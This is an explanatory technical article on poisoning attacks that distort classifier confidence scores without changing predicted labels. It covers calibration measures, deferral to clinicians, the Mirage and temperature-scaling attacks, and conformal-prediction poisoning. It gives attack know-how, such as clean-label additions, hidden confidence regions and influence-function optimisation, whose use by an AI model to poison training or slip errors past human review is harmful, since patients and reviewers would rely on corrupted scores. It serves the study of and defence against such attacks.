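# Training-time poisoning that distorts model confidence without changing predicted labels

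## Confidence scores and the attacks that target them

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts an input, such as a photograph or a heart trace, into one of a fixed set of classes. Along with the label, it usually outputs a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that should give the chance that the label is right. Many systems use this score to accept confident predictions and send doubtful ones to a person. An attacker who can interfere with training may therefore distort the score without changing the predicted labels. This label-preserving attack is a kind of poisoning, which means tampering with how a model learns. It is hard to notice because people usually check a trained model by its accuracy, which stays about the same.

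In *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulated such an attack in a medical setting. They trained a classifier to recognise abnormal heart rhythms in the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, a public collection of recordings, and assumed that a clinician would review every prediction with confidence below 0.9. After ordinary training, 250 wrong predictions had confidence too high to be sent for review. An attack that inflated confidence raised that number to 1,812. An attack that lowered confidence raised the number of correct predictions sent for needless review from 1,647 to 8,465. Lee and colleagues describe accuracy as largely unchanged across their case studies, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect either model. No clinicians took part in the study, and the counts come from applying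 the threshold to the model's outputs.

### From logits to a confidence score

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one real number for each class, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ for an input $x$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(y=c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} \exp(z_k)}.$$

The class with the highest probability is the argmax prediction $\hat{y}$, and its probability is the confidence score $\hat{p}$. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model predicts the first class with confidence 0.67. The label depends only on which logit is largest, while the score also depends on the distances between the logits, so an attack can change the score without changing the label.

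Nothing in the softmax formula makes 0.67 mean "right 67% of the time". Whether it does is a question of calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

so that of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. A model is overconfident if its confidence runs above the rate at which its predictions are right, and underconfident if it runs below.

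Models trained without poisoning are often miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that later architectures only partly correct this overconfidence. Because a clean model's calibration error is rarely zero, researchers have to measure an attack's effect by comparing the poisoned model with a clean one trained in the same way.

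### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The signed ECE (sECE) drops the absolute value and so keeps the direction of the error:

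$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr).$$

Suppose a ten-class model makes 100 predictions, and they fall into three equal-width bins like this:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
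| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.08 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.09. In the signed version, the middle bin has the opposite sign and partly cancels the other two, giving −0.02 + 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.03, a slight overconfidence. Suppose an attacker raises every score to 0.95 without changing any predicted label. The model still gets 66 of the 100 right, but all its predictions now fall in the top bin, so the ECE is 0.29 and the signed ECE is −0.29.

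The signed ECE equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, however the bins are drawn. Large errors can therefore cancel and leave a value near zero, so readers also need the plain ECE. The sign convention varies between papers. Lee and colleagues subtract confidence from accuracy, so negative values mean overconfidence, while in *LiST* (2026) positive values do. All signed values below follow Lee and colleagues.

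ECE depends on an arbitrary choice of bins, a problem that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) discusses. Estimates of ECE from finite samples also tend to be too high, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) shows that this bias is worst for well-calibrated models. A difference of about a point between a clean and a poisoned model on a small test set may therefore mean little.

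The Brier score and log loss are two further measures that need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Both measures depend on calibration and on the model's ability to tell the classes apart, so they are useful as a cross-check on ECE but poor at isolating an attack on confidence alone.

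### Decisions that depend on the score

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence passes a threshold and abstaining otherwise. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) describes two measures of how well this works: coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk, the average loss on those inputs. A higher threshold normally lowers both. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that in 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv thresholded the softmax score of an image classifier and reached 2% top-5 error (the true class missing from the model's five best guesses) at 60% coverage on the ImageNet benchmark.

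How much damage an attack on confidence can do depends on how the operator chose the confidence threshold. If the operator fixed it at 0.9 in advance, assuming that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right, inflated scores let more errors through. An operator who sets the threshold after training, by counting errors on clean held-out data, will largely compensate for inflation that keeps the inputs in the same order. To get around this, the attacker has to change how the inputs rank by confidence.

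Deferral passes a case to a human or another expert instead of using the model's answer. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that hands control to doctors when its confidence is low. The simplest rule compares the confidence score with a threshold. For example, a baseline in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) keeps the classifier's answer when confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise picks an expert at random. The paper also trains a system to choose between the classifier and particular experts, which beats the baseline on accuracy and deferral loss. Such a system does not rely on a single softmax threshold, so evidence about thresholds does not automatically apply to it.

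Breast screening now uses deferral in routine care. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a German system that uses what they call decision referral, in which the AI classifies the cases it is confident about and refers uncertain ones to radiologists. It tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal. Radiologists still read those examinations, and in the group with AI support they sent 8,032 of them on for further discussion and found 20 cancers. In September 2026 the system's maker, Vara (2026), announced European certification for a mode in which no radiologist reads the examinations that the AI classifies as clearly normal. A monitoring system sets and tracks the operating point at each site, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast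 screening AI triage*.

These sources show how important the boundary between "clearly normal" and the rest can be, though none of them concerns an attack. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that once radiologists leave the process, the discrepancy audits that would normally expose reporting errors are no longer available. They suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. This check would also catch some confident errors planted by an attacker.

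Out-of-distribution detection aims to identify inputs unlike the training data so that the model can reject them. A classifier for skin lesions will assign one of its classes to a picture of a shoe, since softmax has no option for "none of these". The standard baseline, which Hendrycks and Gimpel established in 2017, flags inputs with a low maximum softmax probability. Other detectors use the raw logits, the entropy of the probability distribution, or the distance between the input's internal features and those of known examples, so an attack on softmax confidence does not necessarily defeat them. A model can keep a good ECE on an ordinary test set while giving high confidence to inputs it should reject, because the test set contains only familiar inputs.

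### What the attacker controls

Attacks on confidence differ greatly in what the attacker must be able to do. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's capabilities, and four attacker positions matter for confidence.

In data poisoning, an attacker who controls some of the training data adds, alters or removes examples. The poison budget is the share of the data that the attacker may change. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels, so every altered example still has a label that looks correct. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes a data-poisoning method from Zeng and colleagues (2023) that creates a region of high confidence around a chosen out-of-distribution input. An attacker who can also alter inputs after deployment can use a backdoor, which is behaviour learned in training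 that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send the updates to a server, which combines them. Lee and colleagues assume that attackers make up less than half of the participants and can change the data and the training procedure on their own devices, but cannot tamper with the server or anyone else's training. This is more control than data poisoning gives an attacker. Lee and colleagues concede that getting this control on a phone may require breaking the device's built-in protections.

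An organisation that builds a model controls the whole training run, as does any contractor it hires to train the model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that trains its model to have low confidence on applicants from a group it wants to turn away, while still predicting the right outcome for them. The lender then cites the low confidence as grounds for burdensome reviews, and regulators see few outright refusals. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish this from poisoning because the owner corrupts no data and only trains towards a different objective. NIST's category of model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters, is broad enough to include it.

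Some attackers can alter only the test input. They add a small perturbation to an image, for example, which shifts the model's confidence on that image without changing the model. This is not poisoning, but it is a useful comparison, and the work on it contains the most exact definition of preserving a label.

### Strict and loose label preservation

Obadinma and colleagues write that definition as the constraint $\hat{y}(\tilde{x}_i) = \hat{y}(x_i)$, which requires the altered input to receive the same predicted label as the original. Their algorithm discards any change that violates it. The counterpart for poisoning compares the poisoned and clean models on the same input. An attack preserves labels strictly if both models give the same label on every input, and loosely if they only have similar overall accuracy.

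An attacker who must preserve every predicted label can still make calibration much worse. Obadinma and colleagues prove that for a model with accuracy $q$ on $K$ classes, the ECE can reach at most $1 - q/K$ under their most damaging attack. In the worst case, every wrong prediction has confidence 1 and every right one has confidence of about $1/K$, the lowest value that the largest of $K$ probabilities can take. For a ten-class model with 90% accuracy, the bound is 0.91. It also applies to poisoning, because the proof depends only on the labels staying fixed and not on how the attacker changes the scores.

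Loose preservation still allows many predicted labels to change. Two models that each get 900 of 1,000 inputs right can disagree on as many as 200 of them if they err on different inputs. Models also disagree somewhat without any attack. Lee and colleagues trained the same network five times with different random seeds, and the cosine similarity between the logits of any two runs was only 0.84 to 0.87, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. For an attack that involves retraining, a fair test of strictness is therefore whether the poisoned model disagrees with a clean one more often than two clean models disagree with each other.

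Most studies of training-time attacks report overall accuracy and no such comparison, so they establish only the loose kind. Each experiment below counts as evidence for the kind it measured. The difference matters in the arrhythmia case, where Lee and colleagues report only that accuracy stayed roughly the same. Some of the 1,562 additional errors that escaped review may be old errors that the clean model would have sent to a clinician, and others may be new errors on inputs that the clean model classified correctly.

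## Why confidence can change while predicted labels do not

Most classifiers minimise log loss during training, which pushes the confidence score for a class toward that class's share of similar training examples. The predicted label is the class with the largest share. An attacker who alters some of those examples can therefore move the score a long way before the label changes.

### Log loss and label frequency

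Take a region of similar inputs that the model cannot tell apart, so that it gives all of them the same probabilities. Let a fraction $\pi$ of the training examples there have label A and the rest label B. If the model gives A the probability $p$, its average log loss in the region and the derivative of that loss are

$$L(p) = -\pi \log p - (1-\pi)\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-\pi}{p(1-p)}.$$

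The derivative is negative while $p$ is below $\pi$ and positive once $p$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $p = \pi$. The same holds with $C$ classes. If class $c$ has frequency $\pi_c$ and the model gives it probability $p_c$, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c \log p_c = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c \log \pi_c + \sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c \log \frac{\pi_c}{p_c}.$$

The first part does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when every $p_c$ equals $\pi_c$. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) call a loss proper if predicting the true frequency minimises it. The squared error behind the Brier score is proper too.

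Suppose the region holds 90 examples labelled A and 10 labelled B. Training gives A a probability of 0.90. If later inputs have the same mix, the label A is right 90% of the time, so the model is calibrated. The table shows what happens when an attacker changes the training examples but the inputs after deployment do not change.

| Change to the training data | A examples | B examples | Confidence in A | Accuracy minus confidence on clean inputs |
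|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Add 30 B examples | 90 | 40 | 0.69 | +0.21 |
| Add 79 B examples | 90 | 89 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| Relabel the 10 B examples as A | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Add 100 A examples | 190 | 10 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

If an attacker adds 30 B examples to a region with 90 A examples and 10 B examples, confidence in A falls from 0.90 to 90/130, or about 0.69, but the predicted label is still A. Flipping the label takes more than 80 additions, since B must outnumber A. In a training set of 50,000 examples, 30 additions are a poison budget of about 0.06%. The attacker may not need false labels, because one in ten inputs in this region really is a B. Anyone who can collect 30 genuine B examples can add them with correct labels, which is a clean-label attack.

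To raise confidence, the attacker needs a different method. Relabeling the 10 B examples as A, or deleting them, raises confidence to 1.0, although the model is still right on only 90% of clean inputs. Adding A examples is much less efficient, since 100 of them raise confidence only to 0.95 and reaching 0.99 takes 900.

Dataset builders can produce the same inflation unintentionally. Many datasets record only the majority vote of several annotators, which removes the disagreement from the labels. If each of five annotators independently picks A with probability 0.9, the majority picks A 99% of the time, and a model trained on the votes learns a confidence of about 0.99. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses this for logistic regression, a simple model with one coefficient per input feature. It proves that training on majority votes still finds the right decision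 boundary for normally distributed inputs, given enough data. But the coefficients grow by a factor roughly proportional to the square root of the number of annotators, and larger coefficients mean higher confidence. Majority-vote training also gave uncalibrated predictors in the paper's experiments on real datasets. The paper judges calibration against individual annotators' labels, which is the right standard if the disagreement reflects real ambiguity but a poor one if it reflects carelessness.

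Log loss calibrates the model to its training data, including the poison. If the developers set aside part of the poisoned dataset for testing, the label A will be right on about 69% of the test examples in the region, matching the model's score of 0.69. The error of 21 points appears only when they test the model on clean data.

### Where deep networks depart from the simple model

A real network's weights affect every input, so examples added in one region shift scores in others, and the network may be unable to match the label frequencies everywhere at once. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a single input feature. Inputs of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs of the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of either class is therefore 0.5 where the two ranges overlap and 0 or 1 elsewhere. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and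 the curve with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated. A model that always predicted 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss would be higher.

Large networks are more flexible than this, and Błasiok and colleagues work out how much flexibility is enough for calibration. They prove that, for two-class problems, a model is close to calibrated if and only if no simple, smooth adjustment of its output probabilities would lower its loss by much. A deep network can usually represent such an adjustment with a few extra layers, so a well-trained one has probably made it already. They acknowledge that this last step is heuristic. The argument also concerns the loss on the whole population of inputs, while training minimises the loss on a finite sample.

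The gap between sample and population matters most for networks that fit a small training set exactly. Such a network can memorise which 10 examples were labelled B and predict each training example's recorded label with confidence near 1. The label frequency of 0.90 then doesn't directly constrain the network's confidence. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why earlier image classifiers were poorly calibrated while recent models, trained on far more data, are better calibrated.

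In a network of this kind, poison can change labels where the simple model predicts a change in confidence. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained an image classifier to separate animals from objects after relabelling 30% of the cats in the training set as objects. They trained it until it made no errors on that set. It then labelled roughly 30% of cats in new images as objects, while other animals were largely unaffected. Under the simple model, every cat would have kept the label "animal" at a confidence of 0.7. Nakkiran and Bansal found similar behaviour in the labels from other neural networks, decision trees and kernel methods, but they did not measure confidence.

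Their finding suggests that, in the worked example, a network fitted exactly to the 90 A and 40 B examples would label about 31% of new inputs in the region as B, up from about 10% without the poison. If the inputs that are really B can't be distinguished from the rest, accuracy in the region falls from 82% to 65%. If the region makes up 1% of the test set, overall accuracy drops by less than 0.2 percentage points. The attack would then count as label-preserving in the loose sense but not in the strict sense. Whether added examples lower the score or flip labels therefore depends on how closely the network fits its training data.

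### How far the score can move

With $C$ classes, the confidence score can never be below $1/C$, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) notes. This minimum is 0.5 with two classes, 0.1 with ten and 0.01 with a hundred. An attacker can push the score to just above the minimum without changing the label, but only by raising the probabilities of all the other classes together. In the worked example, adding only B examples cannot lower confidence below about 0.5. With ten classes, an attacker who adds examples of all nine other classes until each has 89 lowers confidence to 90/891, or 0.101. This takes 791 additions, compared with 79 to reach 0.50.

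These limits also cap the calibration error. If an attack pushes every score down to $1/C$ and leaves the labels alone, a model with accuracy $q$ has an ECE of $q - 1/C$. If it pushes every score up to 1, the ECE is $1 - q$. A ten-class model that is right 90% of the time can thus be underconfident by up to 0.80 but overconfident by at most 0.10. The overconfidence may still be more dangerous, because when every score is 1, an operator who accepts predictions above a threshold accepts every error the model makes.

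Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, derive ceilings of this sort for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts linked by payments, partly from their connections. They conclude that models with higher accuracy or more classes are more vulnerable. For underconfidence this is correct, and their ceiling is the same $q - 1/C$. For overconfidence they give

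$$\frac{(C-2)\,q + 1}{C},$$

which cannot be right as a measure of miscalibration. For a ten-class model that is always certain and always correct, the formula gives 0.9, although such a model is perfectly calibrated. The slip comes from a step in the proof that counts correct predictions of other classes as if they belonged to the class in question. With the ordinary ECE, the overconfidence ceiling is $1 - q$, which falls as accuracy rises and does not depend on the number of classes.

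The experiments by Dang and colleagues fit this correction. They attacked models on four datasets with five calibration methods each, and the ECE after the overconfidence attack ranged from 0.018 to 0.088. In six of the 20 combinations, the ECE was lower than before the attack, which can happen when the clean model is somewhat underconfident.

Their attack adds or removes connections of the target node at test time, so it is not poisoning. On 100 targets, their method lowered confidence by 0.36 and succeeded every time, while a simpler gradient-based method succeeded on 76. Many of the simpler method's failures involved nodes with a starting confidence of about 0.55, where changing a single connection could make the runner-up class the predicted label. The ceilings describe what the label constraint allows, but an attacker who can make only coarse changes may fall far short of them. The same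 caution applies to poisoning, where the attacker has even less control over individual test inputs.

### Changing the scores in one region

Someone who can set the network's weights directly has much finer control. Rabanser and colleagues prove that any feed-forward classifier can be altered to add a chosen constant to each logit for inputs inside a box-shaped region, while leaving the logits unchanged for inputs outside it. The region can be any box defined by lower and upper bounds on chosen input features. A lender could define one by age and credit score, for example.

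The proof constructs the altered network by adding ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. For each bounded feature, one group of neurons gives a positive signal when the feature is above its lower bound, and another when it is below its upper bound. A further neuron gives a positive output only if both signals are present. The remaining neurons carry this output to the last layer, which multiplies it by the attacker's chosen constants and adds the results to the logits.

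A network of this type computes a continuous function, so its logits cannot jump at the border of the region. They must change across a band near the border, and the attacker can make this band as thin as they like. The lemma also allows only non-negative constants, but this does not really restrict the attacker, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Raising all the other logits by 1 therefore has the same effect as lowering the top one by 1.

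Nothing in the lemma guarantees that labels survive. If the attacker adds $c_j$ to the logit of class $j$, an input $x$ with predicted label $\hat{y}$ keeps that label only if

$$c_j - c_{\hat{y}} < z_{\hat{y}}(x) - z_j(x) \quad \text{for every other class } j.$$

The predicted label stays the same as long as no other class's logit rises, relative to the top class's, by more than the original gap between them. For example, an input with logits 2, 1 and 0 has a confidence of 0.67. Adding 0, 0.9 and 1.9 gives logits of 2, 1.9 and 1.9, which keeps the label but lowers confidence to 0.36, close to one third, the minimum for the top class among three. Adding 1.1 to the second logit instead would change the label.

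The constants are the same throughout the region, so the input with the smallest lead limits how much the attacker can lower confidence without changing a label. If the region also contains an input with logits 2, 1.8 and 0, adding 0.9 to the second logit flips its label. When leads vary across the region, the attacker must accept a small change or divide the region into smaller ones with their own constants, which takes more neurons. Raising confidence is easier because, if every input in the region already has the predicted label A, adding any positive amount to A's logit raises confidence and cannot change a label.

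Rabanser and colleagues call the construction cumbersome in practice. Their Mirage attack instead trains the network towards low confidence with a small bias in favour of the true label. This bias serves the same purpose as the condition above. When they removed it and trained towards exactly equal probabilities for 20 classes, accuracy in the targeted region of CIFAR-100 fell from 92% to 6%, about what random guessing would achieve.

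The lemma proves that networks with hidden regions of distorted confidence exist, and that a model's owner could build one. It does not address whether someone who controls only part of the training data could cause ordinary training to produce such a network.

### Rescaling, regional shifts and reversed rankings

An attack can distort confidence by rescaling all the scores, shifting the scores in one region, or giving wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. All three can leave the predicted labels unchanged, but they do different damage to a system that abstains or defers, and some are harder to repair than others.

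Global rescaling divides every logit by the same temperature $T$. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and raises confidence, while a temperature above 1 narrows them and lowers confidence. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted labels don't change. Dishonest participants in federated learning can try to cause this distortion by training at an altered temperature, though retraining will not rescale the logits exactly.

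With two classes, rescaling also preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence. If $m$ is the gap between the larger and the smaller logit, the confidence score is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}.$$

At any fixed temperature, a larger gap gives a higher score, so the inputs stay in the order of their gaps. With three or more classes, the score depends on several gaps at once, and the order can change. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes and three images:

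| Image | Class probabilities at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 0.3$ | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

At the original temperature, image A has the highest confidence. It has one strong rival class, with probability 0.40, while image B has three weak ones. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 reduces the weak rivals' probabilities to almost zero but leaves the strong rival with a substantial probability, so B's confidence rises above A's. Raising the temperature to 3 puts C's confidence just above B's.

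An attacker who only rescales the logits can therefore change the confidence ranking in a multi-class problem, but probably not by much. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied the reverse case, where a developer adjusts the temperature to improve calibration. On CIFAR-100, this consistently lowered the ECE but left selective prediction performance largely unchanged. They argue that the reordering is inherently limited. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) gives the effect more importance, noting that changing the logit scale can make a softmax-based score look better or worse at selective prediction without changing accuracy.

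Rescaling is also the easiest distortion to reverse. If the attacker has divided every logit by 0.5, dividing by 2 restores the original scores and ranking for any number of classes. The operator only needs to estimate one number, which recalibration on clean data does.

A single temperature cannot correct a shift in confidence that affects only one region of the inputs. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.90 on every input and is right 90% of the time, and an attacker lowers the confidence to 0.69 in one region without changing the labels. A temperature of 0.37 would bring that region back to 0.90 but raise the confidence everywhere else to 0.997. A more flexible correction can also fail if it uses only the confidence, because it must treat the attacked inputs the same as any others for which 0.69 is accurate.

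Such a shift may barely change the usual measurements. Overall ECE rises from 0 to 0.021 if the region receives 10% of the inputs, and to 0.002 if it receives 1%. But with a confidence threshold of 0.8, the system sends everyone whose input falls in the region to review, even though its answers for them are as accurate as for anyone else.

Reversing the confidence ranking does the most damage to selective prediction, because abstention works only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones. Rabanser and Papernot measure the harm by comparing a model with an ideal one that accepts its correct predictions first. If a model gets 90 of 100 inputs right and answers only the 10 it is most confident about, all 10 answers are right in the ideal order and wrong in a fully reversed one. At 90% coverage, accuracy is 100% in the ideal order and 89% in the reversed one, slightly worse than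 answering everything. No threshold helps, because a stricter one rejects correct answers first. Obadinma and colleagues' worst case for the ECE is also a full reversal.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, partly reversed the usual link between confidence and correctness by altering test images. For each image, their algorithm finds a small pixel change that would raise the model's confidence. It applies that change if the prediction is wrong and the opposite change if it is right, and it shrinks the change whenever the label would flip. In their strongest attack on EfficientNet, an image classifier, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong. The model's labels, and hence its accuracy, did not change.

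The algorithm requires the true label of every image it alters. A training-time attacker cannot alter later inputs individually and does not know which ones the model will misclassify, so they would need a pattern that separates likely errors from likely successes in advance. One candidate is a clean model's confidence, which already tends to be lower on errors. An attacker who controls the whole training run could train a clean model, then train a second one to copy its labels but reverse its confidence ranking. An attacker who controls only a small share of the data has no comparably direct method.

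Training choices can nevertheless worsen the ranking unintentionally. Label smoothing, a common technique, takes a small share $\alpha$ of each training label's probability from the recorded class and spreads it evenly over all classes. Under the simple model of label frequencies, this should not harm the ranking, because the learned confidence would be $(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha/C$, which rises with $\pi$, now the frequency of the most common label. However, *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) reports that label smoothing consistently makes selective prediction worse across a range of large-scale tasks and architectures. The paper attributes this to the gradients of the loss, which hold down the largest logit more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. A change to the training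 labels that looks uniform can thus narrow the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, so researchers running a poisoning experiment have to rule out such ordinary causes before attributing a degraded ranking to the attack.

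## Experiments that alter only the training data

If confidence follows label frequency, someone who supplies a small share of the training data should be able to shift a model's confidence on inputs they choose. The most detailed experiment on this is in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which measures confidence by the size of conformal prediction sets instead of the softmax score.

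### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, the coverage. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, describe the split version as the most widely used in machine learning. It has four steps:

1. The developers train the classifier on one part of the labelled data and set another part aside as the calibration set.
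2. They give each calibration example a nonconformity score, which is high when the model assigns the true label a low probability. The simplest choice is $s(x,y) = 1 - p(y \mid x)$.
3. They sort the $n$ scores and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the cutoff $\hat{q}$, where $1-\alpha$ is the desired coverage.
4. For a new input, they include every label whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

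Suppose the calibration set has nine images and the desired coverage is 80%. The model gives their true labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. The cutoff is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The prediction set therefore includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

| New image | Probabilities of classes 1, 2 and 3 | Predicted label | Prediction set |
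|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1 | {1} |
| B | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 1 | {1, 2} |
| C | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 1 | {1, 2, 3} |

The coverage guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. When the score of the new image's true label is ranked with the nine calibration scores, it is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It is among the lowest eight 80% of the time, and the set then includes the true label. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) notes that this holds for any score function, even if the model is badly calibrated. A poor model needs larger sets to reach the desired coverage.

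All three images in the table have the same predicted label, and only the size of the set shows how sure the model is. A hospital could accept predictions whose set contains one label and send the rest to a doctor. An attacker would have to shrink the set to one label to avoid that review, or add a second label to overload the doctors.

Set size is a relative measure of confidence, though, because the cutoff comes from the same model's scores. If an attacker halves the temperature of a two-class model, the probabilities become more extreme on both the calibration images and new ones. The cutoff moves with them, so every prediction set stays the same. Experiments on set size can therefore show that an attack made the model more or less confident on some inputs relative to the calibration examples, but they can miss a uniform inflation of confidence that would make the ECE much worse.

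The guarantee is also only an average, as *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) emphasises. If 1% of inputs belong to some group, coverage could be zero in that group and 90.9% everywhere else, and the overall figure would still be 90%. An attack could therefore greatly reduce coverage on a few chosen inputs without violating the guarantee.

### Poisoning the sets of chosen inputs

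In the attack by Li and colleagues, the attacker picks some target inputs and slips altered images into the training data. The developers then train on the mixture without knowing it. To enlarge the targets' prediction sets, the attacker looks for poison $\tilde{D}$ that maximises

$$\sum_{v=1}^{V} \Bigl( |\mathcal{C}(x_v;\theta)| + \mathbb{1}[f(x_v;\theta) = y_v] + \mathbb{1}[y_v \in \mathcal{C}(x_v;\theta)] \Bigr), \qquad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} L(\theta'; D_{\text{clean}} \cup \tilde{D}).$$

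Here $f(x_v;\theta)$ is the predicted label of target $v$, $y_v$ is its true label and $\mathcal{C}(x_v;\theta)$ is its prediction set. $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of labels in the set. The next term adds 1 if the model predicts the true label, and the last adds 1 if the set contains the true label. The problem has two levels because the attacker chooses the poison but the developers' training run determines the parameters $\theta$. An attacker who wants smaller sets reverses the sign of the size term.

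The formula rewards keeping the target's prediction correct but does not require it. It gives equal weight to one extra label in a set, so it permits label changes that the strict definition rules out.

Set size is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so Li and colleagues optimise a smooth substitute. For each label they want in a target's set, they penalise any amount by which its nonconformity score exceeds the scores of calibration examples. A second penalty pushes the output for the true label above the highest output for any other label, up to a fixed margin. With the score $1 - p$, every non-empty set contains the top label, so this penalty serves both label terms.

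Solving the two-level problem directly would mean retraining the network every time the attacker adjusts the poison. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, avoid this by estimating how the trained parameters $\theta^*$ would move if poisoned examples $\tilde{z}$ replaced the originals $z$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta^* - \tau \Bigl( \sum \nabla_\theta \ell(\tilde{z}, \theta^*) - \sum \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*) \Bigr).$$

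The two sums are the gradients of the training loss $\ell$ on the poisoned and original examples, and $\tau$ is a small step size. The attacker alters the images until this estimated shift points as closely as possible in the direction that helps the attack. A second-order version replaces $\tau$ with the inverse of the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. Its derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which deep networks do not have, so only experiments can show whether the estimate is good enough.

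The table gives the results for attacks that shrink sets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The reduction is the fraction by which the targets' average set size fell. MetaPoison is an older method that relies on retraining.

| Poison budget | First-order: reduction (minutes) | Second-order: reduction (minutes) | MetaPoison: reduction (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.36 (13) | 0.38 (96) | 0.31 (233) |
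| 1% | 0.39 (15) | 0.40 (180) | 0.36 (300) |
| 2% | 0.46 (19) | 0.48 (369) | 0.38 (495) |

The second-order version took 7 to 19 times as long and gained at most 0.02, which is within the reported uncertainty for these two versions (0.02 to 0.05). A quarter of the poison achieved more than three quarters of the effect.

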